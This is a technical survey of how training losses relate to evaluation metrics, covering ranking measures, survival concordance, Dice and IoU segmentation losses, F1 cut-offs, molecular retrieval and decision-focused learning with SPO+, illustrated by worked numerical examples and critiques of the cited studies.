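A team may improve one measure and find that another, which it cares about more, has not improved. Pu and colleagues ask how large the regret on one metric can be when the regret on another is small. With yes-or-no relevance, the same order maximises both AUC and NDCG, but a small departure from it can lower NDCG far more than AUC. If the only relevant result among 1,000 is ranked second, AUC is 0.999 and NDCG is 0.63, shortfalls of 0.001 and 0.37 from the maximum of 1.

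In general, their bound on NDCG regret is a multiple of AUC regret that grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. Their bound on AUC regret is a multiple of NDCG regret that grows only with the logarithm of the length, or with the square of that logarithm when relevant items are rare. A low NDCG regret therefore limits AUC regret much more tightly than the reverse, at least in the worst case. Their simulation adds little support, because they chose by hand where each kind of loss would make its errors and gave the listwise loss less noise near the top.

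They also claim that a model with the best ranking must have the best classification accuracy. This holds only if someone chooses the cut-off afterwards. Subtracting 100 from every score leaves AUC and NDCG unchanged, but if the cut-off stays at 0.5, the model would reject everything.

### A loss whose value follows the metric

Doctors often use survival models to rank patients by risk. The usual metric, the concordance index, is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient who had the event first has the higher predicted risk. Most of these models train on a likelihood. *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) points out that doubling every risk score leaves the index unchanged but generally changes the likelihood, so the loss can fall without the ranking improving. The paper's alternative loss averages $\sigma(-(f_i - f_j)/\tau)$ over comparable pairs, where patient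 $i$ had the event first, $f$ is the predicted risk and $\tau = 0.1$. For small $\tau$, this average is close to 1 minus the index.

They tested it on 18 data sets of clinical records, scans and tissue slides, changing only the loss. The ranking was about as good as with likelihoods. The average index was 0.785 against 0.781 for the standard Cox likelihood on ten sets of patient records, and 0.671 against 0.679 on four sets of tissue slides. But the new loss tracked the index much more closely. Over the second half of training, the rank correlation between a falling validation loss and a rising index was 0.96 to 0.99 for the new loss, and between −0.11 and 0.53 for the established losses. Choosing the final model by validation loss instead of by the index lowered the index by at most 0.011 with the new loss, but by up to 0.11 with one of the others.

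The losses differ less in theory than in the experiments. The sigmoid loss also changes when the scores double. A correctly ordered pair 0.1 apart adds 0.27 to the sum, and the same pair 0.2 apart adds 0.12. The difference is that this effect fades once the gaps are wide. There is also reason to doubt the practical benefit that Chen and colleagues see in not having to recompute the index during computationally intensive training. Computing the validation loss already requires a score for every validation patient, and counting correctly ordered pairs from those scores takes almost no time, even for the 9,105 patients in their largest data set.

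### Tuning the loss instead of replacing it

A smooth stand-in for the metric can also guide training by adjusting the loss rather than replacing it. *AlignedHPO* (Karpukhin and Savchenko, 2026) trains the model on an ordinary classification loss with adjustable settings, such as a weight for each class. During training, it computes the gradient of a sigmoid version of AUC on validation data, then shifts the settings so that the training gradient points more nearly in the same direction. Each update takes 81 milliseconds, compared with 974 for an established method based on implicit differentiation.

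Tuning raised accuracy from 71.3% to 74.8% on an image collection with ten classes and from 39.9% to 42.0% on one with a hundred. In the versions used, the most common class had 100 times as many training examples as the rarest, while the validation and test images were evenly balanced between classes. The comparison did not include a loss with fixed weights that favour rare classes, a common remedy for this imbalance, so part of the gain may come from reweighting that needs no metric.

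Results on face recognition were mixed. Karpukhin and Savchenko tuned a model separately for each of three benchmarks. Only the version tuned for changes of pose improved on its own benchmark, where accuracy rose from 87.3% to 89.3%, but its accuracy on the benchmark for changes of age fell from 86.4% to 82.5%. They suggest that part of the problem is that they tuned for AUC but measured accuracy.

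## Finding objects in images: losses built from overlap

A segmentation model that outlines a tumour on a scan gives each pixel a probability of being tumour. Designers usually score the result by how much the predicted region overlaps the true one. Like a ranking measure, overlap stays constant as the probabilities shift, then jumps when a pixel's predicted label changes. It is also a ratio that involves every pixel, so it does not split into one loss per pixel. Designers can train on a smoothed version of the ratio, or train on cross-entropy and then choose the probability above which the model marks a pixel as tumour.

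### Why counting pixels misleads

Let $A$ be the set of pixels in the true region and $B$ the set that the model marks. The two usual measures are *intersection over union* (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, and the *Dice score*:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If a lesion covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, a model that marks nothing gets 99% of the pixels right but has a Dice score of 0. A model that marks the whole lesion and 150 pixels around it has a Dice score of 0.57, yet pixel accuracy ranks it below the first model, at 98.5%.

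On a single image, IoU equals $\text{Dice}/(2 - \text{Dice})$, so the two measures always rank predictions in the same order. Their averages over several images can give different rankings, as can the averages of squared and absolute error.

### Soft Dice and Lovász-softmax

Soft Dice replaces the yes-or-no mask with the model's probabilities $p_i$. With $y_i = 1$ for pixels in the true region and 0 elsewhere, the loss is

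$$1 - \frac{2\sum_i y_i p_i}{\sum_i y_i + \sum_i p_i}$$

When every probability is 0 or 1, this equals 1 minus the Dice score. The slope for pixel $i$ is $(D - 2y_i)/S$, where $D$ is the current soft Dice score and $S$ is the denominator. Raising a lesion pixel's probability therefore lowers the loss, and raising a background pixel's probability increases it. If the model segments two lesions equally well, one of 100 pixels and one of 5,000, the slope for a pixel is about 50 times as steep in the image with the smaller lesion, because $S$ grows with lesion size.

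*The Lovász-Softmax loss* (Berman, Rannen Triki and Blaschko, 2017) introduces a loss that extends IoU to probabilities in another way. The loss first computes each pixel's error, which is the distance between its probability and its label. It then sorts the pixels from largest error to smallest, and multiplies each error by the amount that $1 - \text{IoU}$ would rise if that pixel were misclassified along with all the pixels above it in the list.

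In a four-pixel image, the first two pixels belong to the lesion, and the model gives the four pixels lesion probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0. The errors are therefore 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The loss takes the errors from largest to smallest and multiplies each by the increase in $1 - \text{IoU}$ from adding that pixel to the set of wrong pixels. Getting only the second pixel wrong would make $1 - \text{IoU}$ equal to 1/2, adding the third would raise it to 2/3, and adding the first would raise it to 1. The loss is $0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{6} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.383$. If all errors are 0 or 1, the loss equals $1 - \text{IoU}$ exactly.

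The Lovász construction gives a convex function of the errors because $1 - \text{IoU}$ is submodular, meaning that a mistake adds no more to the loss when there are already others than it would without them. The Dice loss is not submodular, so the same construction would not be convex for it.

### Small batches and empty images

Neither loss is a plain sum over pixels, so its value depends on which pixels are combined in a single fraction. Suppose a model marks 900 pixels of a 1,000-pixel tumour along with 100 background pixels, and entirely misses a 10-pixel tumour in another image. The Dice scores for the two images are 0.9 and 0, which average 0.45, but pooling their pixels gives a score of 0.90. A designer who cares about the per-image average can train on small batches of whole images, because the gradient is still right on average. Small batches give a biased gradient for the pooled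 score, as they do for precision.

*M-Net* (2026), a network for medical scans, averages the Dice loss over slices, so every slice counts equally, however small its tumour. It adds a constant, $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, to the top and bottom of the Dice fraction to avoid dividing by zero. On a slice with no tumour, the loss is then $1 - \epsilon/(\sum_i p_i + \epsilon)$. If the probabilities $p_i$ add up to 1, the loss is 0.999999 and its slope is about a millionth, so soft Dice does almost nothing to remove false alarms on healthy slices. *M-Net* therefore adds weighted cross-entropy, which has a useful slope on those slices.

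Large scans often have to be cut into patches to fit in memory, and a patch's Dice score is not the same as the whole scan's. This difference seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation*, Eelbode, Bertels and colleagues (2020) trained a network on cubes only 15 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide. On whole scans, training with soft Dice gave a Dice score of 0.717, against 0.671 with cross-entropy.

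### Boxes that do not touch

Many detection systems draw a box around each object instead of marking its pixels. IoU works for boxes too, and the formula is smooth as long as the predicted and true boxes overlap. When they don't, IoU gives the optimiser no direction for moving the prediction. In one dimension, if the true interval is [0, 1], predictions of [2, 3] and [10, 11] both have an IoU of 0, and so does every prediction near them.

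*Generalised IoU*, which *Distance-IoU Loss* (2019) credits to Rezatofighi and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for empty space. Let $C$ be the smallest box that contains both $A$ and $B$. Then

$$\text{GIoU} = \text{IoU} - \frac{|C| - |A \cup B|}{|C|}$$

For [2, 3], $C$ has length 3 and the gap has length 1, so the score is −0.33. For [10, 11], $C$ has length 11 and the gap has length 9, so the score is −0.82. The nearer prediction now scores higher, so an optimiser can use the gradient to move a prediction closer to the target.

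The slope also stretches the box as well as moving it. For a prediction $[l, r]$ to the right of the target, GIoU is $-(l - 1)/r$. Moving the left end towards the target raises the score, but so does moving the right end away from it, because this makes $C$ longer. *Improving Generalization Performance of YOLOv8 for Camera Trap Object Detection* (2024) describes how the predicted box therefore first expands until it touches the target.

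When one box lies inside the other, the penalty is zero and GIoU equals IoU. If the target is [0, 10], predictions of [1, 3] and [4, 6] both score 0.2, so moving the first towards the centre does not reduce the loss. *Distance-IoU Loss* adds a penalty for the distance between the two centres.

### Comparisons in medical imaging

At a large medical imaging conference in 2018, 47 of the 77 papers that used machine learning for segmentation and reported Dice scores had trained with a per-pixel loss. Bertels, Eelbode and colleagues (2019) reported this count in *Optimizing the Dice Score and Jaccard Index for Medical Image Segmentation* and compared five losses on five tasks. Eelbode and colleagues added a sixth task in a 2020 paper. In both papers, they first trained each network on cross-entropy until it stopped improving, then continued with one of the losses. The table gives the 2020 paper's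 average Dice scores on scans or images held out of training.

| Task | Cases | Cross-entropy | Weighted cross-entropy | Soft Dice | Lovász |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 285 | 0.848 | 0.808 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Final stroke damage, MRI | 43 | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.357 |
| Early stroke damage, CT | 94 | 0.463 | 0.487 | 0.538 | 0.508 |
| Molar, dental X-ray | 400 | 0.942 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
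| Bowel polyp, colonoscopy | 1,166 | 0.635 | 0.602 | 0.656 | 0.649 |
| White-matter lesions, MRI | 60 | 0.672 | 0.492 | 0.712 | 0.700 |

The overlap losses beat cross-entropy on every task except the molars, where plain cross-entropy did about as well. The overlap losses did not differ significantly from each other. In the 2019 paper the gap for brain tumours was wider, at 0.768 for cross-entropy and 0.823 for soft Dice, so the size of the gap depends on how well the networks are trained.

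Eelbode and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy did about as well as soft Dice on the molars because foreground and background are closer in size there, but their data make this doubtful. The ratio of foreground to background was almost the same for molars (0.071) as for brain tumours (0.067). When they varied the ratio from 0.05 to 0.5 in the polyp images by ignoring part of the background, the advantage of soft Dice showed no clear trend.

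Many designers now add the two kinds of loss. *Multiplicative Loss for Enhancing Semantic Segmentation in Medical and Cellular Images* (2025) cites nnU-Net, a widely used system that trains on a weighted sum of Dice loss and cross-entropy, and notes that the weight needs careful tuning. *A Comprehensive Study on Medical Image Segmentation using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that combined losses are more common when the object is very small compared with the background, while Dice alone copes with milder imbalance. The choice is evidently still open, since *OREHAS* (2026), which describes a system for measuring inner-ear fluid on MRI, compared five losses before choosing one.

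### The best cut-off is half the best score

The cut-off, the probability above which the model marks a pixel, may better explain the gaps in the table. Eelbode and colleagues noticed that the networks trained on cross-entropy seemed to mark too few pixels at a cut-off of 0.5. That cut-off gives the fewest wrong pixels, but it is generally too high to maximise Dice.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, found the probability cut-off that maximises F1, a measure from document retrieval with the same formula as Dice. Suppose the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies, and the next pixel it might mark has probability $\eta$ of belonging to the object. Marking that pixel adds, on average, $2\eta$ to the top of the Dice fraction, $2|A \cap B|$, and 1 to the bottom, $|A| + |B|$. The fraction rises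 only if $2\eta$ is greater than its current value. The model should therefore mark pixels from most to least probable until $\eta$ falls to half the current Dice score, which makes the best cut-off half the best attainable score.

For the molars, where the best Dice score was 0.944, this rule gives a cut-off of about 0.47, so using 0.5 lowers the score very little. For final stroke damage, the best score was 0.362, so the cut-off should be about 0.18. A cut-off of 0.5 leaves out every pixel with a probability between 0.18 and 0.5. The gap between cross-entropy and soft Dice was indeed largest on the two stroke tasks, which had the lowest scores, and smallest on the molars. The rule is only approximate here because the scores are averages over images. The main comparison also does not include cross-entropy with a tuned cut-off, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the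 loss.

Tuning the cut-off is easy. The designer trains on cross-entropy, tries many cut-offs on held-out images and keeps the one with the highest Dice score. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that some cut-off on the true probabilities gives the best attainable F1, and that a cut-off on any score that ranks the items in the same order can do the same. The main practical risk is overfitting. Lin and Lin explain in *On the Thresholding Strategy for Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification* why a cut-off tuned directly for F1 overfits easily when positive items are rare.

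The rule also has odd consequences, whichever method a designer uses to maximise the score. Lipton and colleagues point out that whether to mark an item with probability 0.1 depends on the other items. It should be marked if it is the most probable in its batch, but not if the others are all at 0.5, because the best F1 is then about 2/3 and the cut-off about 1/3. A model that cannot tell items apart, and so gives them all the same probability, scores best by marking everything. For the 100-pixel lesion, marking the whole image gives a Dice score of 0.02, while marking nothing gives 0. In a system that tags medical articles with 26,853 possible labels, the same logic leads a model to assign rare labels frequently when it cannot predict where they belong.

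### Distorted probabilities and sizes

The slope of soft Dice leads to the same rule. If a share $\eta$ of pixels that look alike belong to the lesion, their average slope is roughly $(D - 2\eta)/S$. This is negative when $\eta$ is above $D/2$ and positive when it is below, whatever the current probability. Training therefore pushes the output to 1 or 0 instead of stopping at $\eta$, as cross-entropy does, so the network learns to apply the cut-off itself and no longer outputs probabilities. Eelbode and colleagues saw this in their example images, where most networks trained on overlap gave values in a narrow range close to 1 inside the regions they marked, while cross-entropy gave a wider range. A surgeon who wants to know which part of an outline is doubtful would learn little from a network trained on overlap.

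The predicted region can also be the wrong size. Suppose 100 pixels certainly belong to a lesion and another 100 around its edge each have a 45% chance. The expected size is the sum of the probabilities, 145 pixels. Marking all 200 pixels gives a Dice score of about 0.84, against 0.82 for marking only the certain ones, so a model trained for Dice would mark all 200 and overstate the size by 38%. Thresholding calibrated probabilities at 0.5 would mark only the certain pixels and understate the size by 31%. If the edge pixels had a 40% chance instead, the best mask for Dice would also leave them out and be too small.

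On the four public data sets, Eelbode and colleagues found that errors in volume were never significantly larger with soft Dice than with cross-entropy, and were sometimes smaller. The outlines were also closer on some tasks. For final stroke damage, the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between two outlines, was 73 with cross-entropy and 47 with soft Dice. But these tests compared masks. If the probabilities are calibrated, adding them up is a simpler and better way to estimate volume, and is correct on average.

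### Weights that depend on the best score

A loss can also score each pixel separately but give missed lesion pixels more weight. Bertels and colleagues proved that no weighting makes the pixel score a good approximation to Dice. If a model marks all of the 100-pixel lesion and 1,000 other pixels, its Dice score is 0.17, but a weighted average of its accuracy on lesion and on background is about 0.90 or higher, whatever the weights. With smaller lesions in larger images, the gap between the two scores can approach 1.

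This proof compares the values of two measures on the same mask. It does not show that training with the right weights leads to a bad mask. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, show how to find such weights for any measure that is a ratio of two averages. Let $F$ be the best attainable Dice score. No model can make $2|A \cap B| - F(|A| + |B|)$ positive on average, and the best model makes it zero. Apart from a constant, this expression equals

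$$-(2 - F) \times \text{missed pixels} \;-\; F \times \text{false alarms}$$

which is a plain sum over pixels, so ordinary surrogates apply. Nobody knows $F$ in advance, but the designer can try a range of values and keep the model that scores best. The method is called METRO.

The formula may explain why weighted cross-entropy did so badly in the medical comparison. For white-matter lesions, the best Dice score was 0.712, so a missed pixel should be weighted 1.8 times as heavily as a false alarm. The experiment instead used the common rule of giving lesion and background the same total weight. With a foreground-to-background ratio of 0.005, this rule weighted a missed pixel nearly 200 times as heavily as a false alarm.

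METRO can also help when the model is too simple for a later change of cut-off to work. Moving a linear classifier's cut-off shifts its boundary but doesn't change the boundary's angle, which may be wrong for the measure. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) gives an example on artificial data where the best possible F1 was 67.5%. Tuning the cut-off raised a cost-weighted support vector machine from 58.0% to this limit, but logistic regression reached only 56.5%.

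Mao and colleagues tested METRO on pairs of classes from three image collections. On CIFAR-10, F1 was 0.900 after ordinary training, 0.904 with a cut-off chosen afterwards and 0.936 with METRO. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 0.968, 0.968 and 0.971. The theory would suggest a smaller gain on CIFAR-10, because at a score of 0.936 the penalties for the two kinds of error are almost equal, at 1.06 and 0.94. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that tests on less balanced data are still needed.

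Its IoU results are harder to interpret. An F1 of 0.90 implies an IoU of about 0.82, but the table gives 0.47 for ordinary training. The printed IoU formula appears to have two signs swapped, and a model could get a perfect score on it by marking everything as positive.

### Matching molecules

Overlap can also be the wrong target when the predicted set is only a step towards another goal. Chemists identify an unknown molecule by breaking it up and weighing the fragments. A model then predicts the molecule's fingerprint, a list of 4,096 yes-or-no entries for small structures it may contain. A program looks for the closest match among up to 256 candidates. Chemists measure the similarity between two fingerprints with IoU, which they call Tanimoto similarity.

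*On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry* (De Waele, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2026) compares several losses on the same kind of network. It reports how similar the predicted fingerprint was to the true one and how often the true molecule came first. Focal loss is a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to entries the model already predicts well. Contrastive loss applies a softmax to the candidates, much like the listwise losses in search. The table gives results in per cent for two collections of measurements, with candidates of equal mass. The similarity figures for contrastive loss come from separate networks tuned for similarity.

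| Training loss | Similarity, MassSpecGym | Correct first, MassSpecGym | Similarity, Enveda-180 | Correct first, Enveda-180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 22.1 | 9.4 | 34.4 | 43.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 21.1 | 15.5 | 32.5 | 53.0 |
| Focal | 21.3 | 17.0 | 31.9 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive | 8.1 | 18.5 | 4.6 | 63.1 |

The IoU loss produced the most similar fingerprints and the fewest correct matches. This can happen whenever the model is uncertain. Suppose the true molecule is X with probability 0.4, Y with 0.3 or Z with 0.3. Y and Z have an IoU of 0.5 with each other but share nothing with X. Predicting X gives an expected IoU of 0.4, while predicting Y gives $0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Training on IoU therefore favours Y, although X is more likely to be correct. De Waele and colleagues also prove regret bounds showing that the conflict between similarity and correct matches can be worse when the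 candidates vary widely in their similarity to each other.

Changing the fingerprint can reduce the conflict. With a type called MAP4, a model trained with the IoU loss ranked the correct molecule first 11.8% of the time on MassSpecGym, while one trained with contrastive loss still did so 18.1% of the time.

The IoU loss's small advantage in similarity may depend on the cut-off of 0.5, which the study used to turn every prediction into yes-or-no entries before measuring similarity. An IoU of 0.22 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.36, and the best cut-off for that score would be roughly 0.18. A lower cut-off might therefore recover some of the one percentage point that cross-entropy lost on MassSpecGym. It wouldn't affect the matches, because the search uses the original probabilities.

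## Predictions that feed a decision: scoring the choice instead of the forecast

A molecule's predicted fingerprint matters only for the candidate it leads to. Much business planning works the same way. A delivery firm predicts the travel time on every road so that a program called a solver can find the route that is quickest under those predictions. Some researchers therefore train the prediction model on the quality of the final choice, which they call *decision-focused learning*. This helps most when the model is too simple to predict well. Training a good enough model on ordinary squared error often leads to decisions that are just as good or better.

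### Decision regret

Suppose two routes will take 10 and 11 minutes. One model predicts 5 and 6 minutes. Its mean squared error is 25, but the solver still picks the faster route. Another model predicts 10.6 and 10.5, which reduces the error to 0.305 but leads the solver to pick the slower route.

Let $c$ be the list of true costs, $\hat{c}$ the forecast, and $z$ a plan, with a 1 for each road it uses and a 0 for each road it doesn't. The plan costs $c \cdot z$. If $z^*(\hat{c})$ is the cheapest plan under the forecast, the *decision regret* is

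$$c \cdot z^*(\hat{c}) - c \cdot z^*(c),$$

the extra cost compared with the best plan in hindsight. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Even a forecaster who knows the exact odds usually has some decision regret, because the hindsight plan relies on costs that nobody knew in advance.

Decision regret is a flat loss. If the second model lowered its forecast for the quicker route from 10.6 to 10.55 minutes, the solver would still pick the slower route, and the regret would still be 1. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on the field, adds that the loss is still flat when averaged over uncertain costs. A small change in the forecast almost always leaves the plan the same, whatever the costs turn out to be.

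### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, replaced decision regret with a convex upper bound that they call SPO+. One way to derive it starts by splitting the cost of the chosen plan into two parts:

$$c \cdot z^*(\hat{c}) = (c - 2\hat{c}) \cdot z^*(\hat{c}) + 2\hat{c} \cdot z^*(\hat{c})$$

The chosen plan is one of the allowed plans, so the left part is at most the largest value of $(c - 2\hat{c}) \cdot z$ over all of them. The chosen plan is also the cheapest under the forecast, so replacing it with $z^*(c)$ in the right part can only raise the total. Subtracting the hindsight cost gives

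$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat{c}, c) = \max_{z}\,(c - 2\hat{c}) \cdot z + 2\hat{c} \cdot z^*(c) - c \cdot z^*(c).$$

This is convex in the forecast, because a maximum of linear functions is convex and the other terms are linear or constant. Any positive multiplier would give an upper bound, and changing it would only rescale the best forecast.

In the example, let $g$ be how many minutes quicker the model predicts the first route to be. The loss is then $\max(0,\, 1 - 2g)$. It is 0 for the forecast of 5 and 6 minutes, where $g = 1$, and 1.2 for the forecast of 10.6 and 10.5, where $g = -0.1$. Elmachtoub and Grigas explain the resemblance to the hinge loss by showing that two-class sorting is a special case of their setting, in which decision regret becomes the 0-1 loss and SPO+ becomes a hinge loss.

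SPO+ has kinks, so the optimiser uses a subgradient:

$$2\big(z^*(c) - z^*(2\hat{c} - c)\big)$$

For the second model, $2\hat{c} - c$ is $(11.2, 10)$, so the second route looks cheaper. The subgradient is $(2, -2)$, so a gradient descent step lowers the forecast for the first route and raises it for the second. The formula uses only the solver's output, so it works with almost any planning problem that has linear costs.

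### When SPO+ is consistent

Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that SPO+ is consistent if the density of the costs is positive everywhere and symmetric about the mean, and the mean costs have a single best plan. The best forecast is then the mean itself. Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, extended this result with bounds showing that a small excess SPO+ risk implies a small excess decision risk.

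Without symmetry, SPO+ can favour the wrong plan. Suppose route A is 1 minute quicker than route B on 60% of days and 10 minutes slower on the rest. B is quicker by 3.4 minutes on average. If the model predicts that A is quicker by $g$ minutes, the average SPO+ loss is

$$0.6\max(0,\, 1 - 2g) + 0.4\max(0,\, 10 + 2g),$$

which is lowest at $g = 0.5$, so the solver picks A. The loss falls at the same rate for each day it gets right, whether 1 minute or 10 is at stake, so the more common days win.

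Squared error avoids this mistake. It is lowest at the mean, $g = -3.4$, where the solver picks B. In general, a plan's expected cost is its cost under the mean forecast, so squared error is consistent with decision regret whenever a single plan is best under that forecast. SPO+ therefore has no advantage over squared error in consistency, and can only improve on it when the model cannot predict the mean exactly.

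### Smoothing the solver or perturbing its inputs

Other methods keep decision regret as the loss but make the plan change gradually as the predictions change. One way is to add a curved penalty to the solver's problem. Suppose the solver can split traffic between the two routes, and the penalty is half the sum of the squared shares. It then sends a share of $(1 + g)/2$ along the first route. For the second model this is 45%, which gives a regret of 0.55 and a slope the optimiser can use. But once the model predicts that the first route is slower by more than 1 minute, the solver sends all traffic along the second and the slope becomes zero. A larger penalty keeps the slope over a wider range of predictions but, as usual, reduces accuracy.

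Adding random noise to the forecast and averaging over several runs of the solver also works. With normal noise of standard deviation 1 on each travel time, the second model picks the right route about 47% of the time, so its expected regret is 0.53, and this falls smoothly as the forecast improves. Adding noise works with any solver, whereas smoothing usually requires access to the solver's equations. If each job must go to a single machine, smoothing also has to allow jobs to be split during training.

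Liu describes other options, such as training a network to output the plan directly, learning a smooth loss that imitates regret, or replacing the solver with a fast neural network. Errors in such an imitation carry over into the training loss.

### The cost of calling a solver

Training with squared error needs no solver, but SPO+ has to solve the problem again for every example at every pass because the forecast has changed. *Decision-Focused Learning*, an experimental survey (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023), reports solving times of about 0.001 seconds for a problem of choosing items for a knapsack and 0.1 seconds for its hardest scheduling problem. At 0.1 seconds per solution, a hundred passes over a thousand examples would take almost three hours of solving. On the scheduling problems, a pass with SPO+ or one of the methods that use noise took almost 100 times as long as one with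 squared error.

To reduce computation, training can store plans that the solver has already found and pick the best of those, calling the solver only 5% of the time. Mandi and colleagues found this much faster, and one such method, a contrastive loss called MAP, usually had about as little regret as SPO+. MAP trains the model so that the best plan scores better under its predictions than the other stored plans.

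*Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition* (Eilles-Chan Way, Percot and colleagues, 2026) instead splits a large problem into smaller linked ones. It reports better results than standard methods on problems with up to eight times more variables than usual in this research.

Besides taking solver time, training on decision losses can be unstable. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) attribute this to losses that are flat in some places and very steep in others. To stabilise training, they mix in the gradient of an ordinary prediction loss and reduce its weight over time.

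### A benchmark of seven problems

Mandi and colleagues compared ten decision-focused methods with a plain prediction loss. They tuned every method for low regret on validation data, then tested it from ten random starting points. The table covers six of the seven problems. It omits the seventh, choosing the top fifth of a list, because the training data contained only the best choices and not the costs, which ruled out a comparison with squared error. I-MLE and Fenchel-Young add noise, QPTL smooths the solver, and DBB estimates a slope by comparing the solver's plans for two nearby forecasts. Ranking losses order the stored plans by cost.

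| Problem | Model | Plain prediction loss | Best decision-focused methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path on a grid with 40 roads | Linear | Best if costs are linear in the inputs, poor if they are strongly curved | SPO+, I-MLE, Fenchel-Young |
| Choosing investments under a risk limit | Linear | Close to the best | SPO+, MAP, pairwise ranking |
| Shortest path across maps from a computer game | Image network | Worst | Listwise ranking, SPO+, MAP |
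| Scheduling jobs when electricity is cheap | Linear | Middling | SPO+, MAP, I-MLE, Fenchel-Young |
| Filling a knapsack | Linear | Worse than SPO+, I-MLE, DBB and QPTL | QPTL or DBB, depending on capacity |
| Matching scientific papers | Small neural network | Similar to most others in two of three versions | I-MLE, QPTL |

No method was best on every problem. SPO+ was the most dependable. I-MLE, Fenchel-Young, DBB and QPTL all did worse than squared error on investments, where the risk limit makes the constraints curved. QPTL did well on matching but badly on scheduling, probably because a schedule that splits jobs is a poor approximation of one that keeps them whole.

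The grid problem allows the cleanest comparison, because the team controlled how nonlinear the true costs were. The costs were a polynomial in the inputs, the team varied its degree, and the model was always linear. At degree 1, where the model could match the true costs, squared error had the lowest regret. It tied with SPO+ at degree 2. I-MLE was best at degree 4, and Fenchel-Young was best at degrees 6 and 8.

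### When squared error learns faster

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, explain why squared error can lead to better choices than scoring the choice directly. Their simplest example amounts to a trader who bets one unit on a price rising or falling. The trader knows a number $x$ between −1 and 1, and the price will fall by $x$ on average, though the actual fall varies. The model predicts a fall of $x - \theta$ and has to learn that $\theta$ is 0. If it learns another value, the trader bets wrongly whenever $x$ lies between 0 and $\theta$, which costs $\theta^2/2$ on average.

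Squared error estimates $\theta$ from the average of all the data. With $n$ examples and noise of variance 1, the average value of $\theta^2$ is $1/n$, so the average regret is $1/(2n)$. The direct method instead chooses the $\theta$ that would have lost the trader least on the training data. This loss changes only when $\theta$ passes one of the observed values of $x$, so it is the same for every $\theta$ between two neighbouring values. In 500 simulations at each of several sizes from 32 to 2,048 examples, regret fell in proportion to $n^{-1.02}$ with squared error and $n^{-0.669}$ with the direct method. Ten times as much data therefore reduced regret by a factor of about 10 with squared error and less than 5 with the direct method.

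The general result depends on how often two plans are almost equally good. Suppose the share of cases in which the best plan beats the next best by at most $\delta$ is proportional to $\delta^\alpha$. If the model class contains the truth, then under some technical conditions Hu and colleagues prove that regret is at most about $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$ with squared error and $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$ with direct minimisation. In the trader's case $\alpha = 1$, which gives $n^{-1}$ and $n^{-2/3}$, close to the simulated rates. They also prove that no method can improve on the slower rate in general if the only assumption is that the class contains the right decision rule. Squared error does better because it also uses the size of the costs.

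These rates do not apply directly to SPO+, so Hu and colleagues tested it on the 40-road grid, with costs that were a polynomial of degree 5. They trained three kinds of model with each loss. With a linear model that included all the right polynomial terms, squared error had lower regret than SPO+. With a linear model in the raw inputs alone, SPO+ did better, though its regret was still substantial. With a kernel model, which can approximate a wide range of curves, squared error again had lower regret, close to its regret with the right terms. The kernel comparison may be slightly unfair to SPO+, because with more than 500 examples the SPO+ problem was too slow to solve exactly and the team had to use stochastic gradient descent.

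### When the model class is wrong

A small example shows how SPO+ can help when a model is too simple. Traffic on a main road has five equally common levels, numbered 0 to 4. The main road takes 9 minutes at levels 0 to 3 and 29 minutes at level 4, while a back road always takes 10 minutes. The model must predict the main road's time as a straight-line function of the traffic level.

| Traffic level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
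|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time, main road | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 29 |
| Line fitted with squared error | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| Line fitted with SPO+ | −20.5 | −10.5 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 19.5 |

The line with the lowest squared error sends drivers along the back road at levels 2 and 3, which wastes a minute each time. More data would not help, because no straight line has a lower squared error. The SPO+ line has a squared error about nine times as large but always puts drivers on the faster road. Its SPO+ loss is zero, and every other line with zero SPO+ loss predicts −20.5 minutes or less on an empty road.

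Those forecasts are useful only for this one choice. If the back road closed and the firm wanted to tell a customer when to expect a parcel, the model could not help. Hu and colleagues consider this a drawback of decision-focused training, since planners often want to inspect a forecast or change the constraints. A model that could predict each traffic level separately would not need the compromise, because squared error would then recover the true times.

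SPO+ may also fail to find the best decisions in a restricted class. The hinge loss is a special case of SPO+, and the one-parameter classifier that got nine out of ten items wrong had the lowest hinge loss in its class. The evidence for using SPO+ with a wrong model therefore comes mainly from experiments.

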